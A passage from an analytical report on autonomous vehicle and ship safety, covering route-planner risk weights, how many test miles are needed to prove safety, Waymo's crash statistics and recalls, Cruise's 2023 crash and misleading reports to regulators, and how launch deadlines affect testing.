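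Later trouble with the police is harder to interpret. *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By* (Woodard, 2026) describes a video of a Waymo in San Francisco trying to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* (Hogan) reports that California barred Waymo from its freeways that month after a series of incidents, including one involving a rolling police roadblock, and that the company issued a recall. An assertive car might be quicker to pass slow vehicles, but even a timid one would pass a roadblock it did not recognise.

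### Cost weights in a ship's route planner

Ships face a similar choice when they plan a route. The shortest way into a harbour may run close to rocks or other vessels, while a longer way costs time and fuel. Gezer, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Informed Path Planning*, present software for autonomous ships that makes this trade-off explicitly. The planner builds up possible routes from short straight legs and looks for the one with the lowest total cost. The cost of each leg is

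α × length + (1 − α) × β × accumulated risk + γ × turning

The weights α, β and γ set how heavily the planner counts distance, risk and sharp turns. A network of linked probabilities estimates how likely and how severe a collision or grounding would be, based on factors such as water depth, distance to shore and the courses of nearby ships. The planner turns these estimates into a score between 0 and 1, counting one catastrophic outcome, such as a death or the loss of the ship, as much as four critical ones, such as a hull breach. It then adds up the score along the leg, so a 1,000-metre leg with an average score of 0.1 has an accumulated risk of 100.

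The formula has no separate terms for time or fuel. The simulated ship travels at a constant 3 metres per second, so a longer route always takes longer, and distance is also a rough guide to fuel use.

The researchers set α at 0.1 and β at 100 and tested the planner in a simulated entry to the harbour of Kristiansund, Norway. They did not compare routes under different weights, but the effect is easy to work out from the formula. Suppose a ship can take a 1,000-metre channel with an average risk score of 0.1, or a 1,500-metre detour with an average score of 0.02. If we ignore turns and keep β at 100, the costs are as follows.

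| Weight on distance (α) | Cost of the channel | Cost of the detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9,100 | 2,850 | Detour |
| 0.9 | 1,900 | 1,650 | Detour |
| 0.95 | 1,450 | 1,575 | Channel |

When α passes about 0.93, the choice changes and the ship takes on more than three times as much accumulated risk to save less than three minutes. The published weights are far from that threshold, but a shipping company under pressure to keep to a timetable could cross it by changing one number. Someone watching the ship would not notice the change unless they knew the alternatives.

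Gezer and colleagues also set a hard limit, so the planner rejects any leg on which it finds a risk score above 0.15, however short the route. If part of the channel scored 0.16, the ship would take the detour even with α at 0.95. A limit like this stops a company from accepting a brief but serious danger to save a little time, although the company can still raise the limit. Uber's software instead had a hard limit on braking, which restricted the car's response to danger.

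A company cannot use the scores to predict how many accidents it will have. The researchers chose the network's settings themselves and did not calibrate them to accident data, so a score of 0.1 does not mean one accident in ten voyages. Nobody could use these weights to calculate how much harm a company accepts for each minute saved. The planner also does not account for the international rules for avoiding collisions, and it may pass another ship on the wrong side if it rates the risk there as low.

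### Disclosing speed and accuracy

A planner that computes for longer can find a better route, but the ship keeps moving in the meantime. In the Kristiansund simulation, the planner had about 17 seconds to produce each new plan, enough to consider roughly 1,640 points. Considering twice as many points would take about four times as long.

Cooper and Levy (2022), in *Fast or Accurate?*, argue that regulators need to understand the trade-off between how quickly an autonomous car makes decisions and how accurate those decisions are. One camera may see a pedestrian before another does, and combining their views takes time. The car may brake too late if it waits for the cameras to agree, but it may act on a mistake if it doesn't wait. Engineers have to decide how much accuracy is enough, and Cooper and Levy want policymakers to have tools for assessing that decision when they set safety standards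 and when they work out why a car crashed.

For this to work, developers would have to disclose more. Because US carmakers certify their own compliance, the regulator has to gather the evidence itself if it suspects a defect. Disclosure would make it harder for a company to pass off a deliberate choice as an unavoidable error. If a regulator had known about Uber's one-second pause before the crash, it could have asked what protected pedestrians during that second and whether one operator was enough.

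A single figure for speed or accuracy would reveal much less. The right balance between the two differs between a car park and a motorway, and it can change with every software update. A neural network that learned to drive from examples may have no explicit threshold to disclose. Companies can also reduce the trade-off by buying faster computers, so a regulator would need to know whether a slow decision was due to the limits of the technology or a cheap processor. An accurate account of the timing of Uber's software would not have exposed its failure to retain Herzberg's earlier positions.

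Test results would be more useful. A regulator could replay the same recorded scenes through every developer's software and compare the missed hazards, false alarms and response times. Developers would also list any rule that delays or limits braking and explain why it exists. The regulator would have to keep some scenes secret and replace them regularly, because developers would otherwise tune their software to the test.

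## What it costs to prove a system safe

Replaying recorded scenes can show that one version of the software misses fewer hazards than another, but not how often the car will kill someone. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so a fleet can drive millions of miles without a death and still be more dangerous than the drivers it replaces.

Finding out whether a self-driving car is safe takes a lot of driving, and companies are tempted to cut testing. Boeing, for example, cut 2,000 hours of regression testing from the MAX programme. Another month of tests improves safety only if the company is willing to delay the launch or change the design because of what it learns. A developer with a clean record also risks spoiling it by driving another million miles.

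### 275 million miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, calculated how much driving would be enough. Let F be the probability of a death in any one mile. If every mile carries the same independent risk, the probability of driving n miles without a death is

(1 − F)ⁿ

Suppose the cars are exactly as dangerous as human drivers, so F is 1.09 in 100 million. To claim with 95% confidence that its cars are no worse than that, a developer needs a clean record so long that such cars would have only a 5% chance of achieving it by luck. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives

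n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3 / F ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph cover 21.9 million miles a year, so they would need about 12.5 years to drive 275 million miles. If each car carried a test driver paid $50 an hour (an invented figure), wages alone would come to $2 a mile, or $550 million in total.

A good system can easily fail this test. Cars twice as safe as human drivers would have only a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, and cars ten times as safe would have a 74% chance. After one death, reaching the same confidence takes about 435 million miles in total, and after two, about 578 million.

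Showing that a system is better than human drivers takes much longer, according to Kalra and Paddock's figures, which are all for 95% confidence.

| What the developer wants to show | Miles needed, counting deaths | Miles needed, counting reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if none occur during the test | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The true rate to within 20%, if it is close to the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
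| 20% better than human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million |

The last row is for cars that really are 20% better and a test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the cars were only 5% better, a test that counts deaths would require 215 billion miles of driving.

### When the software changes

The calculation assumes that F stays the same throughout the test, but a major software update can change it. In *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, Zipper (2026) reports that safety engineer Philip Koopman, Widen's co-author, suggests companies "reset the odometer" after major updates. Waymo was driving over 4 million miles a week in early 2026. At that pace, 275 million miles takes about 16 months, so a company that makes major updates more often than that would never finish the test.

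A full reset would also throw away useful evidence, since a change to how the car pulls over has little bearing on how it brakes. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases because separating them would leave too few crashes to compare. But a large total hides recent changes. Waymo drove roughly 50 million of its 271 million driverless miles between April and June 2026. If its rate of injury crashes had doubled in those three months, its reported 82% reduction would have fallen only to about 79%.

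Even a small fix needs new evidence that it works. Waymo issued a software recall in December 2025 because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the regulator began examining in November 2026 whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said it had fully deployed the new software. Waymo had reported no collisions.

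### Cheaper kinds of evidence

Simulation lets a developer repeat a deadly situation without hurting anyone. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the human drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But people had caused all of these crashes, so the test didn't cover mistakes that only a machine would make. Robotaxis have, for example, driven into flood water and stopped at junctions during a power cut. Simulations can also make a system look safer than it is, as when Volvo assumed perfect sensors in its rerun of the Tempe crash.

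On a test track, engineers can use real sensors and brakes and control the conditions. Henry Liu, who leads a transportation research centre at the University of Michigan, told Zipper that he wants designed experiments like these that account for weather and road conditions. Controlled tests work well for a part with a narrow job. Manufacturers can test curtain airbags in a laboratory, for example, because the conditions are easy to define and recreate, as Kalra and Paddock point out. But nobody can list everything that happens in city traffic. A track test also doesn't show how often each situation comes up, so it cannot produce a crash rate.

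Another approach is to count less severe crashes, which are common enough to compare. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, a reply to Zipper, defends this as standard practice when the worst outcome is very rare. But counting them doesn't prove that robotaxi crashes turn fatal about as often as other crashes. Liu suspects that robotaxi crashes could be deadlier, because passengers in hired cars are less likely to wear seat belts.

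An autonomous fleet with far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would also have fewer fatal crashes, unless its crashes were much more likely to be fatal. Human drivers in four of Waymo's cities had about 68 crashes with non-fatal injuries for every fatal one, according to data compiled in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). A fleet with 82% fewer injury crashes would match their rate of fatal crashes only if it had one fatal crash for every 12 injury crashes, more than five times the human proportion.

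A safety case can combine all these kinds of evidence. Waymo says it breaks down the possible hazards, sets acceptance criteria and assesses the evidence before it deploys a system, and later uses crash statistics to check the process. A company can finish a safety case before launch, as some regulators now require, whereas a count of deaths comes too late to inform the decision to launch. But a safety case covers only the hazards the company thought of, and outsiders cannot check evidence the company keeps to itself. Kalra and Paddock expected some uncertainty to remain whatever methods developers used.

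### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo's published record is the strongest evidence that a commercial developer can build a safe autonomous system. Its latest comparison covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area through June 2026.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
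|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The human benchmark comes from police-reported crashes and state mileage data for passenger vehicles in the same areas. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, which tend to have higher crash rates. It also raises the human injury figure to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%.

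The comparison leaves out freeways, crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, and crashes in which the Waymo was legally parked. These rules match how police data count vehicles, but they can hide harm that robotaxis cause by stopping in the wrong place. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes an October 2025 case in which a Waymo that was not cleared for freeways drove onto one by mistake and stopped in the right lane, just past an entrance ramp. A car trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Nothing hit the Waymo, so the crash would not count against it even if the comparison included freeways.

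Understanding AI reviewed 78 crashes that involved driverless Waymos and caused an injury or set off an airbag in the seven months to mid-March 2026. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Where the Waymo's own behaviour might have contributed, the problem was nearly always excessive caution, such as stopping in a bad place or for too long.

Waymo's employees did the comparison, although they published their methods in peer-reviewed journals and the data are public. Liu told Zipper that he had seen no unbiased, transparent analysis of autonomous vehicle safety. Teoh and his colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, have since produced one. They read the reports of hundreds of crashes from 2021 to 2024 and kept those that a reasonable person might have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles,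 Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries.

IIHS estimated the human injury rate at 1.49 per million miles, less than half of Waymo's benchmark. It did not adjust for unreported crashes or weight the figure towards busier districts. But it excluded minor Waymo crashes, which lowered Waymo's rate to 0.28. The two methods are quite different but give almost the same percentage reduction, which is good reason to believe it. The IIHS results varied more between cities. Waymo had only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers in San Francisco, and slightly more than them in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS also had to rely on Waymo for the mileage data.

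Some of the reduction comes from having fewer people on board, since nearly half of the driverless Waymos in the IIHS crashes were empty. Empty cars cannot explain the similar fall in airbag deployments, because airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside. The newer-than-average age of Waymo's cars doesn't fully explain the reduction either. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites an analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than people driving recent models.

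The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so Waymo could beat it and still be worse than a careful driver. Comparing Waymo with professional drivers would be a harder test. Impact NYC, a New York group, claims that Waymo has a higher rate of serious crashes than the city's for-hire fleet, though Miller, who writes a newsletter on transport, rejects the claim. Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher at George Mason University, objects that any safety claim is incomplete unless it details how much remote staff help the cars. The crash rates already reflect that help, but they might rise if Waymo gave each remote worker more cars to look after.

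### Why Waymo does not pass the fatality test

At the end of June, Waymo was less than 4 million miles short of 275 million, and at its usual pace would have passed it in July. But the test requires zero deaths, and by September 2025 Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes. In one, a speeding driver ran into a line of stopped cars that included a Waymo. In the other, a motorcyclist hit a Waymo from behind and another car then struck and killed him. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports a third death, in Dallas in August 2026.

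Waymo does not appear to have caused either of the first two. But if it left out deaths that were not its fault, it would have to compare itself with a human rate with the same exclusion. That rate would be lower, so the test would require more miles. Waymo also drove its miles with many versions of the software and mostly on city streets, while the figure of 1.09 covers every kind of road in the country.

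Matthew Raifman, a safety researcher at Berkeley, told Zipper that Waymo's death rate was higher than the average American driver's. Waymo's cars were in two fatal crashes in 127 million miles, or one per 64 million, while human drivers have one death per 80 million miles. The Argument points out that this compares crashes with deaths. A crash between two cars that kills one person adds one death to the national count, but is a fatal crash for both cars. Human drivers are involved in one fatal crash per 56 million miles, slightly worse than Waymo. Koopman prefers to divide each death among the vehicles involved, which gives Waymo 0.47 deaths.

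There have been too few deaths for any of these calculations to be conclusive. Waymo agrees that it has not driven far enough to draw conclusions about deaths alone. Koopman estimates that a clear comparison will require about 2 billion miles, which would take another eight years at the pace of early 2026, or less if the fleet keeps growing.

There is good evidence that Waymo prevents injuries, and it probably prevents deaths too. That does not prove that commercial interest made it safe. Waymo pays for many of its own crashes, but it also has a rich parent company, Alphabet, and it spent 11 years on the project before offering the public driverless rides. Koopman, in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, warned that the danger would come if Alphabet pushed Waymo to expand too fast.

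### What other operators publish

According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo is the only company that provides its U.S. driverless mileage. Companies have to report crashes to NHTSA but not mileage, so outsiders can't calculate the other companies' crash rates. Tesla also redacts most of the important details from its crash reports, including the account of what happened. Zoox reported five injury crashes between August 2025 and mid-March 2026, and May Mobility reported two. Those counts mean little without mileage, and they include crashes involving cars with a safety driver.

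The Chinese operator Apollo Go announced in February 2026 that it had driven more than 118 million driverless miles, but the Chinese government publishes no crash data. In April its robotaxis stopped all over Wuhan, some of them on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed.

Waymo has a commercial reason to publish its safety results because they are good. By Akerlof's reasoning, customers should be suspicious of a company that publishes nothing, although a small operator may have driven too few miles to show anything. Teoh and colleagues want regulators to make companies report their mileage by month and location, and whether anyone was supervising the car. Companies could then no longer publish only when their results are good.

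### Launching before the system is nearly perfect

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND argued in 2017 that waiting for better evidence or better software also does harm, because people go on dying in ordinary cars. According to Waymo's summary of RAND's modelling, launching a system only slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting years for a much safer one.

A hypothetical example shows which assumptions matter. Suppose a region has 1,000 road deaths a year, and driverless cars take over another 4% of all driving each year after launch. They are 10% safer than human drivers for the first ten years and 90% safer after that, and launching early doesn't change when they improve.

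| Choice | Deaths avoided over 20 years |
|---|---|
| Launch now | 5,800 |
| Wait ten years | 1,980 |
| Launch now, but the cars are 10% more dangerous than human drivers for the first ten years | 5,360 |
| Launch now, but a backlash bans the cars after five years and adoption starts again ten years later | 600 |

In the example, launching early saves many more lives, but only 220 of them in the first ten years. Nearly all the benefit comes from having more driverless cars on the road by the time the software is good. That depends on adoption continuing, and a bad crash can stop it. The Tempe death and the Cruise dragging each shut down a programme. But the example may understate how many lives are lost by waiting, since developers learn from driving on real roads and the software might improve more slowly without it.

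The example also assumes that total driving stays the same. Cheap and pleasant rides could increase it. If a car is 10% safer per mile, travelling 11% further would cancel the benefit. If it is 82% safer, people would have to travel more than five times as far to cancel it.

Nobody could verify a 10% improvement before launch, because showing that a system causes 10% fewer deaths than human drivers would take about 51 billion miles of driving by Kalra and Paddock's formula. A company that promises a slight improvement could be launching a system like the one in the third row of the table, where 220 more people die in the first ten years.

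Passengers choose to ride, but pedestrians and other drivers may never have agreed to share the road with a car that is still being tested. Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, quotes a neurosurgeon who compares Waymo's results with a medical trial that doctors stop early because the treatment works so well. Unlike pedestrians, though, volunteers in a trial have consented to take part. Koopman expects the public to compare robotaxis with human drivers one incident at a time, whatever the average shows, especially when children are in danger.

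Pedestrians never consented to the risk from human drivers either, and Waymo's figures suggest that its cars reduce that risk. Its cars had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, where human drivers would have had about 93. The objection about consent is much stronger against a company that launches with no comparable record, because it exposes bystanders to a risk it has not measured. Kalra and Paddock suggest pilot studies before widespread use, which would limit how many people are exposed while evidence is gathered.

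## Launch deadlines and fixing software after release

A developer that delays launch until it has good evidence of safety may run out of money first. Until the company earns fares, investors pay for the cars, engineers and testing, and they usually want progress by a certain date. Remote updates make an early launch more tempting because a company can correct some mistakes across a whole fleet within days.

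### What investors can see

Koopman (2022), in *The effect of AV company business models on safety*, argues that the way developers raise money can work against safety. Venture capital may commit a company to having a product within five years, which has proved far too short to develop automated driving and deploy it at scale. The company can revise its plan and raise more money, but investors look for milestones in the meantime. New functions and the removal of the safety driver, the employee who sits behind the wheel during tests and takes over if the software errs, are much easier to show investors than a better hazard analysis.

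Owners who plan to sell the company have even less reason to wait. Suppose a buyer would pay $2 billion for a developer that already runs without safety drivers and $1.5 billion for one that does not. Even if removing the drivers before the sale risks a crash that would make the company worthless, the owners gain on average as long as that risk is below 25%. A crash after the sale costs them nothing. A buyer who could judge the safety work would offer less for a rushed launch, but Koopman warns that outsiders can struggle to tell real safety work from "safety theater" without a close look at the company's practices.

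He also thinks some founders misunderstand the problem. People who come from research or consumer software may sincerely believe that a system becomes safe once its bugs are gone.

Koopman disputes the usual reply that self-interest will keep companies careful because an unsafe company will not last. He accepts that a company planning to run its technology for decades has a reason to reach at least some level of safety, but says many business plans are shorter than that. He offers no cases or figures, and he expects some companies to resist the pressure better than others.

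### Cruise in 2023

Cruise, majority-owned by General Motors (GM), once had almost exactly the kind of funding Koopman describes. In 2018 SoftBank's Vision Fund agreed to invest $2.25 billion, but $1.35 billion of it was due only when Cruise's cars were ready for commercial deployment. Cruise opened driverless rides to the public in February 2022. GM bought out SoftBank the next month and invested the $1.35 billion itself, so that condition cannot explain what Cruise did in 2023.

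GM told investors in 2021 that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030. By the third quarter of 2023, Cruise was losing more than $700 million a quarter and racing Waymo for the same cities.

In August 2023, California's Public Utilities Commission let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. A week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had the company halve its fleet in the city. Cruise continued to expand elsewhere. In November, The New York Times reported that Cruise insiders blamed a culture, led by the chief executive, Kyle Vogt, that put speed ahead of safety.

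After a crash on 2 October, a Cruise car pulled over with a pedestrian underneath it, dragging her about 20 feet. The engineering firm Exponent later found that the software had mistaken the impact for a side collision, after which it was programmed to pull over. If it had recognised a frontal impact, the car would have stayed where it was. This looks like a technical error, and no public evidence links it to a deadline.

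A slower expansion might not have exposed the error either. When Cruise recalled 950 cars that November, it estimated that without the fix, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about 5 million driverless miles. At that rate, another 5 million would have had only a 5% to 39% chance of producing such a crash. Engineers could have found the problem more cheaply by putting a dummy under a car on a test track, if someone had thought of it. Rapid expansion increases the number of miles the fleet drives before anyone finds a rare fault.

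There is better evidence that commercial interests influenced what Cruise told regulators. The day after the crash, Cruise staff met city, state and federal officials and tried to show them a video of the whole event, but did not mention that the car had dragged the woman. The DMV said the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise's written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

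Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and Cruise published the firm's report in January 2024. The report found that poor internet connections had probably kept some officials from seeing the full video, and that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the meetings. The lawyers blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that Cruise's leaders had set out to deceive anyone. Employees had fixated on correcting press reports that their car, rather than another driver's, had caused the crash.

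That fixation is indirectly linked to commercial interest, because a company protecting its reputation has a reason to control what people hear about its crashes as well as to prevent them. Cruise's staff were right that another driver had started the accident, but they concentrated on that point when regulators most needed to know what the robotaxi had done next.

Cruise's fines were small compared with its losses. It paid $112,500 to the Public Utilities Commission and $1.5 million to NHTSA. In November 2024 it accepted a $500,000 criminal fine and admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. That admission goes further than anything Quinn Emanuel found. The three penalties total about $2.1 million, which is roughly what Cruise was losing every six hours in late 2023.

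Losing the permits did far more damage. Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide, Vogt resigned and the company cut about 900 jobs. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it. GM cited the time and money needed to expand and growing competition. Both problems had worsened during the year that Cruise's driverless cars were off the road.

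### A deadline set by the Navy

Governments can also set deadlines. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a $1 billion programme to field thousands of aerial and maritime drones within 18 to 24 months. US commanders wanted swarms that could hinder a Chinese advance across the Taiwan Strait. Ukraine's drone boats, which inspired the swarms, cost about $250,000 each and mostly rely on remote control. The American boats were supposed to work together without human command and could cost a few million dollars each.

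The Navy had two accidents in tests during the last weeks before the August 2025 deadline. In one, on 23 June, a support boat was towing a drone boat built by BlackSea Technologies when someone sent "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on", according to The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025). The drone accelerated, and the support boat capsized, throwing its captain into the water. The captain was not hurt.

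*The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), a Reuters investigation published by Dawn, describes a July test off California as a showcase for the Pentagon's top drone boats. During the test, a boat made by Saronic stalled. While officials tried to fix its software, a boat made by a rival, BlackSea, hit it at speed, rode over its deck and carried on.

One anonymous source with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents came from software failures combined with human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. The Navy, BlackSea and Saronic declined to comment.

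Buying boats and autonomy software from different companies can make this kind of fault more likely. Buying them separately helps the Navy compare suppliers and replace a poor one, but somebody has to pay to test the products together, and a tight deadline leaves less time for testing.

After the July collision, the Defense Innovation Unit, which had acquired technology for the tests, indefinitely paused a contract worth close to $20 million with L3Harris. The company supplied autonomy software for some of the boats. Two people told Reuters about the pause but gave no reason for it, so the pause does not establish that L3Harris's software was at fault. L3Harris would not discuss the contract, but Toby Magsig, who oversees its autonomy software, said the company stands behind the product's "safety, integrity and capability".

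The Pentagon called its testing "competitive and iterative". That is a reasonable defence, since trials are meant to expose faults and nobody was seriously hurt. But the Navy had committed at least $160 million to BlackSea, which was building dozens of boats a month and had delivered more than 100. When boats are delivered before testing is finished, any fault the tests expose may already be in them.

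The Navy's incentives differ from those of an owner who plans to sell. It keeps the boats, so it suffers if they don't work, and it sees delay as a military risk. Its suppliers' incentives are closer to those Koopman describes. Investors had recently valued Saronic at $4 billion although the company had not announced a major contract, so a showcase mattered a great deal to it. But nothing published shows that the Replicator deadline caused either accident, and someone can also send the wrong command in an unhurried test.

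### Sell first, fix later

*Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2006) models a software company deciding when to release a product that still has bugs. Writing a patch costs about the same whether a thousand customers install it or a million. The larger the market, the more reason the company has to release early, with more bugs, and invest in patching afterwards. A manufacturer of physical goods lacks this advantage because it has to pay to repair each one.

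In the model, a monopolist releases software later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. When two companies compete, the one with the more valuable product enters first. Its customers may be better off even if the first version is buggier, because they get it sooner and the company gives them better support.

A simplified version, with invented numbers, shows how cheap updates affect the launch date of an autonomous car. A company plans to sell 100,000 cars, and its software has 200 defects. Each week of testing removes about a tenth of those that remain, so after t weeks there are

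D = 200 × exp(−0.1t)

Each week of delay costs $1 million. If each defect left at launch costs the company c million dollars, its total cost is t + c × D. Another week of testing avoids about 0.1 × c × D, so the company launches when this falls to 1, or

D = 10 / c

Suppose a fix costs $100,000 in engineering, and the company can send it to every car remotely. Then c is 0.1, and the company launches after 7 weeks of testing with 100 defects. If each car also needs $50 of workshop work, c rises to 5.1, and the company launches after 46 weeks of testing with about 2 defects.

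Now suppose each defect does $50,000 of harm a week to bystanders until the company repairs it. Remote repair takes 4 weeks, so the defect does $200,000 of harm, while workshop repair takes 40 weeks, so the defect does $2 million of harm.

| Repair method | Share of harm the company bears | Weeks of testing | Defects at launch | Harm to bystanders | Total cost, including delay and repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
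| Workshop | None | 46 | 2 | $4 million | $60 million |
| Remote | None | 7 | 100 | $20 million | $37 million |
| Remote | 30% | 12 | 63 | $12.5 million | $30 million |
| Remote | All | 18 | 33 | $7 million | $28 million |

In this example, remote repair cuts the harm from each defect by nine-tenths. But if the company pays for none of the harm, it launches with so many more defects that bystanders suffer about five times as much harm in total. Society as a whole still gains, because customers get the cars 39 weeks sooner and each defect costs less to repair. Making the company pay for the harm keeps most of that gain and reduces the harm to bystanders by two-thirds.

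Arora and his co-authors wrote about products whose bugs mainly affect the people who buy them. Those customers can pay less for a buggy program or wait for the next version, but pedestrians have neither option when a car's software is buggy. The finding that a monopolist releases software too late may therefore not hold for cars.

The example also relies on the optimistic assumptions that the company finds every defect within weeks and that each fix works and breaks nothing else. The flaw behind the Cruise dragging might have gone undetected for tens of millions of miles and been discovered only when it injured someone, and a software update contributed to Amazon's two drone crashes.

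But fast repair does protect people from defects that companies would have missed no matter when they launched. Waymo began sending a fix for 3,871 robotaxis on 16 June 2026 and had updated every car in driverless use by 29 June, according to its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). For its school-bus recall of December 2025, Waymo had updated all the affected cars before it filed NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). In an ordinary recall, owners have to bring their cars to a dealer, and many never do. Waymo owns its cars, so it does not have to persuade anyone to accept a repair.

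### Waymo on the freeway

The June fix was for cars that drove into freeway construction zones. Waymo had begun offering freeway rides to the public in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles in November 2025, Fox News reported. The launch followed years of driving on California's highways, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026).

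The dates below come from Waymo's June filing and from two accounts of its November filing, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) and *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six incidents in Phoenix in which Waymo cars pass ramp closure signs and enter construction zones; Waymo then restricts freeway driving |
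| 18 May | Seven cars in the Bay Area drive between cones into closed lanes; Waymo restricts freeway driving again the next day |
| 8 June | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 16 June | Waymo begins installing new software |
| 25 June | Waymo begins to resume freeway driving |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more entries into closed lanes |
| 6 November | Waymo updates the software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes |
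| 9 November | Three more cars enter closed lanes |
| 11 November | California's freeway bar takes effect |
| 19 November | Waymo files a second closed-lane recall, without a finished remedy |

After the Phoenix entries, Waymo first tried to make the cars better at recognising and responding to freeway closures. These changes did not stop the May incidents, in which the software either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The wrong priority could simply be a mistake in weighing one danger against another. The June software was supposed to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help.

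Public freeway rides then returned gradually, starting in Phoenix, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*. The November recall lists no entries into closed freeway zones before October, so the June fix may have helped for a while. But Waymo's cars entered these zones at least 13 times in the 38 days to 18 May and 11 times in the 40 days to 9 November. Without knowing how many freeway miles they drove in each period, nobody outside Waymo can tell whether the risk per mile had fallen.

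California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety". It cited three cars that entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame and a car that tried to get past a police traffic break, and said the incidents had continued despite earlier restrictions and fixes. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* dates the Burlingame incident to 5 November, before the update. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*, published on 17 November, places it in the previous week, which would fit the three entries of 9 November. Either way, there were three entries after the update.

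Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents. It described the circumstances as unusual and the episodes as "largely isolated", and called the recalls a standard part of refining its technology. The absence of collisions and injuries is evidence in Waymo's favour, but a robotaxi at freeway speed could kill a road worker, and a few dozen harmless entries into closed lanes would not rule out a substantial risk. If each entry had a 1 in 20 chance of causing a serious injury, a company would still have about a 29% chance of seeing none in 24 entries.

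Waymo paused freeway service in its other markets after California's order. Its interim remedy for the November recall is to keep driverless cars off freeways. It responded similarly to flooded roads in the spring, tightening its weather limits and updating its maps while it worked on a permanent fix, according to NHTSA. These restrictions cost the company fares but protect people immediately, and few makers of privately owned cars could impose them so quickly.

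A second recall filed the same day concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. Waymo had finished the update for this problem on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

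It is unknown whether commercial pressure shaped Waymo's return to freeways in June. Freeway routes make trips faster and the service more attractive, so Waymo had a commercial reason to restore them quickly. But it had restricted its own cars twice that spring, and no public document shows anyone overruling a safety concern to bring the routes back. The Safety Board's records and any tests it reviewed before 25 June could settle the question.

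Waymo began to resume freeway driving nine days after it started installing the June software. To show with 95% confidence that updated cars wrongly enter fewer than one in 1,000 road closures, Waymo would need about 3,000 closures in a row without an entry, or more than 330 a day for nine days. Simulations and staged closures could supply many of them. Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists in the cars, so it can also collect data from real closures before it asks California to let the driverless cars back.

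## Saving crew and operator wages

Waymo has to pay the trained specialists in its freeway test cars for as long as they stay aboard. Removing paid people is often the largest saving that autonomy offers, but it has to cover the cost of the sensors, software and remote staff that replace them. The saving varies widely. Benson, Sumanth and Colling, in *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants*, put crew at 37% of the lifetime cost of freight shipping. On a large bulk carrier, which spends far more on fuel, the figure is nearer 7%.

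### What a ship's crew does besides steering

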